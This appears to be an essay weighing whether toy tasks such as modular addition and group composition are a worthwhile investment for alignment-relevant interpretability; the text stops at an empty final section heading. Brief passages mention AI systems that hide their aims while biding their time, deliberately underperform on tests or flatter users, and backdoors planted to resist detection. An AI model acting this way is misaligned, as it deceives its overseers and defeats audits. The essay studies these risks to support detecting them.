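# Are algebraic toy tasks a good investment for alignment-relevant interpretability?

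## What algebraic toy tasks are and what an investment in them is meant to buy

An algebraic toy task is a small training problem for a neural network in which a mathematical structure determines every correct answer. The best-known example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on such tasks and found that the networks sometimes master them only long after memorising their training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the procedure that one such network had learned. Researchers study these networks, which have no practical use of their own, in the hope of learning something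 about neural networks in general. Some also hope that what they learn will help make advanced AI systems safe.

### What interpretability is for

A developer chooses a neural network's architecture and training data but doesn't write the algorithm it follows. An optimiser produces that algorithm by adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input) until the outputs are good. Interpretability is the study of the trained network. Its "mechanistic" branch tries to recover the algorithm by examining the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on a given input. Researchers call this reverse engineering because it resembles turning a compiled program back into its source code, a comparison Neel Nanda made in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk.

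*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for "understanding" a network. Knowledge of the network's mechanisms has to let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

Several such goals come from alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. One is to find hidden aims. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, described a future in which developers have built a system that seems aligned, but they cannot tell whether it is aligned or biding its time. Both kinds of system would pass the same behavioural tests, so any evidence that distinguishes them has to come from inside the system.

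A related use is auditing a model before release. Most current evaluations cover only inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model may deliberately underperform on a test or give users answers that match their beliefs, and that an auditor with access to the internals could search for the mechanism behind such behaviour. They consider some such audits feasible already, because even a crude internal signal that only correlates with deception can show an auditor where to look.

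Interpretability might also help predict failures that no test has yet provoked. For example, a model may contain a backdoor, a trigger planted during training that switches on harmful behaviour. Ordinary evaluations may never include that trigger, but someone who understood the mechanism could still know about the behaviour.

How much all this is worth depends on how much time and labor it ends up taking. Nanda told AXRP that it would be reasonably useful, though not incredibly so, if a large team could spend two years on a single system and notice that it was misaligned. Getting a fair idea within a day of whether a system is deceptive would be more useful, and an automated check that other alignment researchers could run on their own techniques would be more useful still.

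### Features, circuits and groups

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In an example from Nanda's talk, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's Claude models. When they artificially kept that feature active and asked the model about its physical form, the answer was that it was the bridge.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, which needs two components to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" once and now reaches "Ada" again. The first component has already marked each word with the identity of the word before it, so "Quill" is marked "preceded by Ada". At the second "Ada", the later component finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Quill" comes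 next.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7. The identity is 0, and 4 is the inverse of 3 because 3 + 4 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 7. The ways of reordering five objects also form a group, with 120 elements. The order of operations matters in this group, since swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

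### The standard experiment

Power and colleagues took an operation on a finite set of symbols, such as division modulo 97, and wrote out the full table of results. They trained a network on part of the table, and it then had to fill in the rest, as in a Sudoku. They represented each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure. The input didn't show that 12 comes after 11 or that it has two digits, so the network could learn such relations only from how the symbols combine.

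Their network was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In their most striking run, they trained it on half of the division table. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 optimisation steps, but needed close to a million steps to do equally well on the hidden half. They named this late jump from memorising to answering unseen cases "grokking". They left out weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, in that run to show how long the delay can be. They used weight decay in most of their other experiments, and found that it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions.

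Nanda and colleagues simplified the set-up further, and their version has become the usual reference point. They used a single layer, addition only, and p = 113. The input has three symbols: a, b and an equals sign.

- An embedding table turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers.
- Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, carry what is needed from a and b to the position of the equals sign.
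- A layer of 512 neurons (the "MLP" layer) processes the result. Each neuron outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged.
- A final table, the unembedding, produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 226,000 parameters. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an illustrated explainer from Google, describes an even smaller network that learned addition modulo 67 with 24 neurons and 3,216 parameters.

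There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, roughly 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a full pass through the training pairs. In all five runs, the network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. In the main run, accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

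The delay depends on the amount of training data and on restraints on the weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised immediately. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised by the end of training, and without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights it never did. In over a thousand training runs on a related task, Pearce and colleagues also found that the network only memorised when weight decay was too low and learned nothing when it was too high.

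### The algorithm the network learns

The network places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, which gives the remainder after division by p. The network does this in parallel on several circles with different frequencies. The frequency k is the number of times the points go around the circle as the input runs through all its values. Nanda and colleagues describe the computation in four steps.

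1. For each of a few frequencies k, the embedding table converts a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Quantities that vary with the input as a sine or cosine in this way are Fourier features.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/p, they are cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
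3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The sines and cosines of c are constants stored in the weights, so this step needs nothing beyond a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the results. Apart from a weighting factor for each frequency, the score of c is the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over the frequencies k in use.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. When p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, this happens only if c is the right answer, and then it happens at every frequency.

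Step 2 is awkward because it requires products, and a network's layers mostly compute sums. Attention provides some of the products, because a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both can depend on the inputs. Neurons can provide them too. If a neuron squared its input x + y, the result would contain the term 2xy, and Pearce and colleagues prove that a network of squaring neurons can solve modular addition exactly. The neurons described above do not square their input, but their nonlinearity is similar enough to squaring for the construction to work approximately.

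A small case shows the arithmetic. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is c = 1. At frequency k = 1 each unit is a seventh of a turn. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities in step 2 combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is exactly the position of the number 1 on the circle. Steps 3 and 4 then give each candidate answer these scores:

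| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency k = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still score 0.62. At k = 2 the next-highest answers are 4 and 5, and at k = 3 they are 3 and 6. When the network adds the three columns, each wrong answer's high score in one column is offset by its lower scores in the others, and only the right answer keeps its full score.

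The size of the gap matters because a network converts its scores into probabilities, and training rewards it for giving the right answer a high one. Under the usual conversion, the scores for k = 1 alone give the right answer a probability of 31%, while the three frequencies together give it 85%. Part of that gain comes from the scores being larger, but tripling the k = 1 scores raises the probability only to 59%. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a network does better by combining several frequencies than by amplifying one.

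The need for more than one frequency grows with p. At p = 113 and frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores leaves it near 0, while the right answer gets 2. A few of the 56 distinct frequencies are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, used three or four each, with different values.

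The evidence that the network works like this comes partly from fitting its scores and partly from removing frequencies from them. A weighted sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounts for 95% of the variation in the main network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies, performance suffered markedly. Removing everything except the five improved performance, reducing the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70%. Later researchers have found that other training settings produce different mechanisms, and there are rival accounts of some of the networks, so the finding is less general than this case suggests. It does extend to other architectures, since *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. *Fourier Circuits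 in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to sums of up to five numbers, which one-layer transformers also learn.

The network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to do so. Sharkey and colleagues cite this result as a sign that AI systems may solve even simple problems by methods people would not have guessed, and that researchers need ways to discover these methods.

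### From modular addition to any finite group

Modular addition is a special case of group composition, the task of predicting the product ab of two elements a and b of a finite group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on this task in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In addition modulo 113, the group consists of the rotations of a regular 113-sided polygon. Their proposed algorithm uses matrices where the Fourier algorithm for modular addition uses points on a circle. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of ab, and an irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller independent blocks. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse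 of c and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is the result when c = ab. For rotations, the matrices are two by two and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation. For the 120 permutations of five objects, their main network used two representations, one made of four-by-four matrices and one that records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Together these explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Other researchers have since interpreted such networks differently.

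### Four questions for an investment

A network that adds modulo 113 doesn't need a safety audit, because it has no hidden goals and anyone can quickly check all 12,769 of its answers. Studying it can therefore help alignment only indirectly. Nanda's interview with AXRP describes two ways interpretability in general could help. It could be a tool for checking whether a particular advanced model is safe, or a science that finds general facts about how networks work, with benefits that nobody can specify beforehand. Nanda found the first reason somewhat more compelling, and he was not sure that a better science of deep learning would reduce the danger from AI at all. But he added that it can be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic research. Work on algebraic tasks is mostly science, although part of the hope is that it also improves the tools.

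For alignment, whether these tasks are a good investment of researcher time depends on four things: whether the result transfers, whether someone would have found it anyway, how much work it takes, and whether it arrives in time. A bad enough answer on any one of these can make the investment a poor one, regardless of the others. For example, a result that never transfers is of no use to alignment, even if it took no work to find.

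Transfer means that a finding or method from toy networks also works on large language models. A finding would transfer if, say, a language model did some of its arithmetic on circles. A method would transfer if a test for claimed algorithms, developed where the true answer is known, caught errors in explanations of a large model. The induction circuit is an example of successful transfer, though it came from small language models rather than an algebraic task. Researchers first identified it in two-layer networks, and Nanda told AXRP that they then found it in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Chughtai and colleagues write that if different networks learn similar things, insights from small models will carry over to the models in use. If they don't, the paper says, researchers may still learn some general principles but should shift their effort to automated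 methods that work on large models directly.

The value of funding a result also depends on whether and when others would have found it anyway. Grokking was a finding about generalisation, which learning theorists study for its own sake. Power and colleagues had already noticed circles in the output weights of their modular addition networks before Nanda and colleagues explained what the circles were for. Theorists have continued to work on the problem, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) presents its account mainly as a contribution to research on how networks learn features. If such researchers would have reached a given result a year later without safety funding, then a safety funder who paid for it only got it a year sooner, which may still be worthwhile but is worth much less than the whole result.

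The size of the investment is easy to misjudge, because these tasks need so little computing. Power and colleagues noted that their experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor, and Pearce and colleagues observe that one can easily train thousands of such models. The scarce resource is skilled people. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that their measures of training progress apply only to small networks on one particular task. The investment should therefore be weighed against whatever those people would otherwise have done, which might include work on a language model. The research could also do harm, because knowledge of how networks learn can help people build more powerful ones. Nanda called this by far his strongest guess at how his own work might do net harm, and gave the example of a new architecture that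 seemed to owe something to the research on induction heads. He was less worried about small models and general insights than about work that debugs the most capable systems.

Timing matters because an understanding of hidden goals is of little use if it comes after developers have released systems that have them. In the case of modular addition, researchers reverse-engineered the Fourier algorithm a year after the first report of grokking, but explaining why training arrives at that algorithm has taken much longer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* claimed in February 2026 to cover the whole path from training to finished network, at least for two-layer networks. In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* still described the question of why training should produce Fourier features as not fully answered. An auditor might never need that answer, since an audit concerns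 the network that exists, not why training produced it. But for anyone who hopes to predict what a large model will learn before it has learned it, nearly five years is slow progress on one of the simplest tasks available.

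## The case for understanding small networks completely first

Some researchers see this slow progress as a reason to study small networks more, because people who still struggle to explain a network that adds two numbers can hardly expect to explain one that writes software. Others argue that understanding lasts, that simple cases have led to theories in other sciences, and that basic research can prove useful in unpredictable ways. Most people who make these arguments are thinking of neural networks in general, so each argument needs a further premise to support work on algebraic tasks in particular.

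### Small networks before large ones

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, released a set of test cases called *AlgZoo*. It contains recurrent networks and transformers for four kinds of simple algorithmic task, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter model but failed.

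Both of these networks look for the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 the answer is the first position. The network reads one number x at a time and updates a list h of hidden values by the rule

h(new) = ReLU(W·h(old) + v·x),

where W and v are weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a further table of weights turns h into a score for each position.

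The simplest version has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. This version stores the first number, x₀, in the two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. When the second number, x₁, arrives, the neurons change to ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is x₁ − x₀ and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number gets the higher score. This is the right answer because the smaller of two numbers is the second-largest. The trained network does almost the same thing with slightly uneven weights. ARC calculated from the unevenness that the trained network should err about once in 13,000 sequences, very close to the error rate in tests.

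This calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation. A "mechanistic estimate" derives a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting mistakes. ARC judges such estimates in two ways.

- **Comparison with sampling.** Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.
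- **Surprise accounting.** This method counts, in bits, everything about the network that the explanation has to take as a coincidence. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and relative sizes of the weights cost 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients cost 4, and two near-equalities cost 22, which makes 40. ARC speaks of full understanding when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It considers 40 a plausible match.

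| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

The standard is strict because ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare events. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an estimate from the weights might not.

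ARC made some progress on the 432-parameter network. One neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more compare the latest number with the largest of the others, and two of these leave out one earlier number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum of the rest is the second-largest number when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have connections too dense to interpret this way, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

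One reader who took up the challenge in the comments found a formula that fitted four of the neurons well, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that accuracy rose to 100% when every input except the two largest was set to zero, and that switching off almost any neuron did severe damage. In this reader's account, the hidden values move along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output weights use the angle to determine the position. A correction about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Estimating accuracy would require deriving these patterns from the weights, but so far the reader had mostly observed them. The reader next tried breaking the computation into linear pieces, but did not claim to have met ARC's brief.

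The argument for starting with small networks because they are easier applies only to people who want to understand large models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, now aims for partial understanding that is useful for safety. For people who do want complete understanding, ARC has a strong argument. Language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who fully understood a language model would have to understand how a network performs them.

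The argument supports algebraic tasks less clearly. ARC lists modular addition and group operations among earlier attempts at full understanding, but the AlgZoo network it studied most closely performs a task that isn't based on a group. That network is also some 500 times smaller than the one for modular addition and has been harder to explain, so size is a poor measure of difficulty. Fourier analysis had already given mathematicians the right coordinates for modular addition, but they had nothing comparable for finding the second-largest number. Algebraic tasks are worth studying as an early step if their methods carry over to networks without such a ready-made description. There are slight signs that they might. ARC used approximate symmetries to analyse the 32-parameter network, and group theory is the mathematics of symmetry. The spiral, if that finding holds up, also resembles the circles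 of modular addition. A method from group tasks that produced the missing estimate for the 432-parameter network would be much better evidence.

Even then, understanding small networks completely might not require many more people to analyse them by hand. ARC describes its analysis as a warm-up for algorithms that would produce the estimates automatically, and it doubts whether "interpretability" is the right word for that.

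### Understanding that outlasts particular models

Advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives this as a main reason to aim for complete understanding. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. People who know the mechanism can better predict which changes to a system would break it, and may get some warning before it fails.

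Gao also argues that a method can be a necessary step even if it never works on a large model. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Ana". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and they did not try to explain the MLP layers. Gao's team trains language models in which most connections are zero, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because these models were built to be easy to interpret. The technique also can't scale to frontier models. But Gao thinks researchers would learn a lot from a completely interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

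According to Gao, every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and try to tighten them over time. One commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer toy models, and to move to two layers and then four only after fully understanding the previous stage.

Another commenter thought the goal was unattainable, because a capable AI system absorbs so much of the world's detail that no human mind can hold it all. A more modest goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the system that overturns it. The commenter had also grown less optimistic about getting good evidence, and settling for that is more or less the pragmatic camp's position anyway. Networks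 sometimes compensate when a researcher removes a component, which hides what the component did, and some attention heads push against the answer the network eventually gives. Still, the commenter liked most of the research Gao describes, wanted it in the overall portfolio, and thought much of it more likely than the alternatives to apply to future systems.

This objection hardly applies to algebraic tasks, because a network that adds modulo 113 has learned nothing about the world beyond a table of sums, and one person can keep its whole algorithm in mind. Such a network is a good place to look for the first explanation that passes a very strict test. But success there is weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a language model, because the small network lacks the detail that makes a language model hard to understand. Durability isn't enough either, since the trigonometric identities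 in the Fourier algorithm will always be true, whether or not any future AI system uses them. Gao's argument therefore applies to algebraic tasks only if what researchers learn from them transfers to other networks.

### Toy networks and narrow slices of real ones

Researchers who study real language models instead of toy networks usually examine one narrow behaviour at a time. The 2022 study, for example, covered only sentences of a single form. Some interpretability researchers doubt that this teaches much more than interpreting a small network trained on those sentences alone.

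The argument for understanding small networks first is that language models seem to store many features on top of one another. A researcher who studies only one kind of sentence, such as sentences about Ana and Tom, sees only the parts of the network that those sentences activate. Other text activates overlapping features, and a component that seemed to have one function turns out to have several. The explanation may then be wrong even though it passed every test on the original sentences. With a toy network, a researcher can check the explanation on everything the network was trained to do, and any remaining gap shows up as unexplained error.

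If this is right, choosing toy networks gives up less than it seems to, because the alternative is also further from understanding a real model than it appears. But the people who make this point also see the limits of toy networks. A small network often has so much spare capacity that its features needn't overlap, so studying it avoids one of the main difficulties of real models. It may also solve the task differently from a large model. And some questions are about one particular model, such as why it behaves strangely in a certain situation, and can't be answered by studying a separately trained toy network.

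### Solvable cases and a theory of learning

Physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom because they could solve its equations exactly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the study of neural networks is starting to develop in a similar way. The emerging theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would predict broad quantities, such as a network's error during training, from its architecture, data and training rule. Their evidence includes solvable special cases, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite size, and empirical laws such as the steady fall in error as models grow. They also cite progress in predicting the effect of training settings and patterns that recur across very different networks.

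One of their main examples is the deep linear network, a chain of matrix multiplications without the nonlinear steps in between. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved its training equations in 2014 for suitably chosen starting weights and data. In the two-layer case, let s be the strength of a pattern in the data and u the strength with which the network has learned it. Then, in suitable units of time,

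du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The network learns each pattern slowly at first because u is small, then quickly, then slowly again as u approaches s. It learns stronger patterns sooner. Starting from u = 0.001, it half-learns a pattern of strength 2 in 1.9 units of time and one of strength 1 in 3.5. The example is relevant to ordinary nonlinear networks because researchers often see them learn simple functions before complicated ones too.

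Theory of this kind has already had practical uses. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to adjust training settings as a network gets wider. Developers can now find a good learning rate on a narrow, cheap model and use it for a much wider one. This is good evidence that idealised cases can inform practice at scale. However, the method helps developers by making powerful models cheaper to train, which does not directly help alignment.

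Simon and colleagues hope to give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, or that a circuit sits in a particular part of the network. A theory could show when such assumptions hold, which would matter, for example, to an auditor who looks for deception along a single direction. It could also explain how circuits form during training, since researchers have mostly described finished networks. Simon and colleagues compare theory to physics and interpretability to biology, with interpretability supplying phenomena for theorists to explain.

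Algebraic tasks have a place in this programme. The paper includes modular arithmetic among the few partly solvable settings that, like real networks, are nonlinear in both the inputs and the weights. It also cites Fourier features in algebraic tasks among its examples of interpretability findings that prompted new theory. The step from theories of these tasks to a theory of large models is more doubtful. Simon and colleagues write that each solvable nonlinear case captures only part of the picture and that no unified framework has emerged. They also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and a one-layer network trained on a multiplication table may well be one of them.

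ARC's researchers think that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters must become easy before understanding networks with billions can. Simon and colleagues, however, expect very large networks to be simpler in some respects, much as a gas of countless molecules obeys a simpler law than a handful of molecules would. They can both be right, because ARC wants to explain one particular network, including its errors, while Simon and colleagues want to describe averages over many networks. But a funder who finds those averages more useful has less reason to start with small networks.

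Such a funder might also pay theorists directly. If the aim is a principled theory of deep learning, interpretability is a roundabout way to get it, and its best contribution may be to show where existing theories fail. Simon and colleagues expect answers to their ten main open questions within a decade, which is late for anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner. They respond to the worry that AI will work out the theory before people do by arguing that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from humans working with AI, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

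### Basic research and unpredictable returns

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the demand for a path to impact in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of course. Ngo argued that it is almost impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had the theories. Researchers who consider only plans they expect to help within ten years are therefore likely to miss such breakthroughs. Ngo later added that interpretability and the mathematical study of agents were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good.

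Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that anyone who thinks such work can substantially reduce the risk should generally prefer it. Ngo clarified that the contrast was between engineering and science, where science meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Shah accepted this but noted that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what universities call science.

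Their disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. A researcher who spends years on modular addition gives up something valuable if many modest improvements add up to safety, but little if they don't. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that made the problem urgent, so following curiosity isn't automatically safe.

Some interpretability findings have had unforeseen uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and a finding about "register tokens" with better image models. These cases support Ngo's claim that a finding can be useful in ways its discoverers did not plan. But both uses made AI systems more capable, which is the harm Nanda worried about. The findings also came from models of language and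 images, so they are weak evidence about what algebraic tasks will produce. Newton and Darwin are also weak evidence, because we don't know how many inquiries driven by curiosity led nowhere.

David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, gave a related defence in a workshop talk in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field with Venetian glassmaking around 1600. The craftsmen made spectacles, which were useful. Galileo then pointed a telescope made with the same glass at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text.

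The correction matters for algebraic tasks because, without it, the argument from basic research would justify studying almost anything. Researchers can claim Galileo's kind of curiosity if they use modular addition to investigate a question about networks in general, such as why grokking happens. The claim is much weaker if their reason for working out the algorithm for another group is that nobody has done it yet.

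## The objection that researchers study these tasks because they are easy

Critics suspect that researchers choose toy tasks more because they are easy than out of curiosity about networks in general. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability, made this complaint in a series of blog posts in 2023. He argued that people need interpretability to find faults in AI systems that matter, yet AI safety researchers kept studying toy networks trained on toy tasks. The work he criticized included studies of image models and small language models, as well as Nanda's work on modular addition.

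Casper argued that researchers gave no safety reason for choosing these tasks, that the tasks have solutions simple enough for a person to guess, that the analysis takes a great deal of expert labour, and that it had not produced tools that could compete with other ways of finding and fixing faults. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

### How researchers chose the tasks

Casper did not find any of the tasks especially relevant to safety, and the papers did not explain the choice of tasks. He worried that if researchers try many tasks and publish only those whose networks turn out to be readable, networks in general will look more readable than they are. He compared this to p-hacking, in which researchers run many statistical tests and report only the successful ones.

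Nanda came to modular addition through the first report of grokking. He told AXRP that his reaction was, "I have no idea what is happening here. Also, this is a tiny model." He thought he should be able to reverse-engineer something so small. The network's size was therefore part of its appeal, as the critics suspect. But on this account the puzzle came first, and Nanda did not go through a list of tasks until he found a readable network. This answers the worry about selection in this one case, but it doesn't show that studying the task helps with safety.

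Casper also accused interpretability researchers of presenting a few attractive neurons and ignoring the rest. This criticism hardly applies to modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues tried to account for the whole network. Casper conceded that their work was thorough enough to leave "little room for plausible doubt" about how the network worked.

### Whether a person could have guessed the algorithm

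In Casper's account, researchers reverse engineer a network by proposing an algorithm it might be running and then testing whether it does. He told AXRP in 2023 that the testing was tractable and that proposing the algorithm was the hard part. To propose one, a researcher can start from a description of the task, from examples of inputs and outputs, or from the weights. Computer scientists have long worked on the similar problems of writing programs automatically from a specification, inferring them from examples, and translating them between languages. All remain difficult at scale, and a neural network is harder to translate than a program because nobody designed it to be read.

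Casper argued that toy tasks let researchers avoid this difficulty because a person can easily think of a program that solves them. He cited the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that nobody should use deep learning on such problems. People train networks on problems they cannot write programs for. When an advanced system fails in a high-stakes setting, the cause is therefore unlikely to be a mechanism that someone can guess.

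The network doesn't do modular addition the obvious way, which is to add the two numbers and subtract p if the total is p or more. When Nanda first published his analysis, he wrote that he had neither predicted the network's algorithm nor encouraged the network to learn it. He told AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to find the algorithm and another week or two to refine his account. He said it now seemed natural to him but was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

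Nanda added that a DeepMind researcher had independently come up with the same algorithm. He concluded that people working on the problem could reasonably arrive at it without an unlikely insight.

One blog post, a *short remark on the subjective mathematical naturalness of* the algorithm, offers a reason why they might. The network receives each number x as a list of p entries, with a 1 in position x and zeros everywhere else. Write this list as a function 1ₓ(t), which equals 1 when t = x and 0 otherwise. The list for the correct answer is then

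1ₓ₊ᵧ(t) = Σₛ 1ₓ(t − s) · 1ᵧ(s),

where the sum runs over all positions s, counted modulo p. A term is non-zero only if s = y and t − s = x, so the result is 1 exactly when t = x + y. Mathematicians call this way of combining two lists a convolution. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list as a mixture of waves, turns a convolution into a separate multiplication for each frequency. To someone who sees the problem this way, sines and cosines are the natural choice.

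Some readers of the short remark thought its argument was hindsight. One would have been far more impressed by a prediction than by a justification nine and a half months after the discovery, but later agreed that finding the right way to look at a result is progress. Another pointed out that ordinary addition, with no remainder, is also a convolution, so the argument should predict Fourier features there too. This reader instead expected a network to learn the sizes of the numbers and add them. A third thought the clock arithmetic taught in schools would have been a fairly good prediction of the algorithm.

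Casper was wrong if he meant that anyone could immediately have said what this network was doing, but a weaker form of his argument mostly holds. The right hypothesis was available in existing mathematics, and at least one person reached it by thinking about the task. An auditor has no comparable body of mathematics that lists the ways a language model might represent a plan to deceive. ARC's researchers failed to explain a small network that had no ready-made description, which suggests how much difference such a description makes.

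Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested another reason to start with toy problems when he interviewed Casper. He mentioned a theoretical result that someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult problem about graphs, even with full access to the weights. Reading every possible network may therefore be hopeless, and developers may have to train networks with a structure people can read. Filan said researchers could use toy problems to learn which structures help.

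Casper liked the idea of building more readable networks but wanted researchers to work on it directly by combining existing techniques, such as removing unnecessary weights and training against adversarial inputs. Filan's suggestion supports algebraic tasks only if they reveal something about structure that developers don't already use. Results on modular addition suggest that weight decay can favour a compact algorithm over memorisation, but weight decay was already part of the standard optimiser, which Nanda used.

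### Labour, tools and the comparison with science

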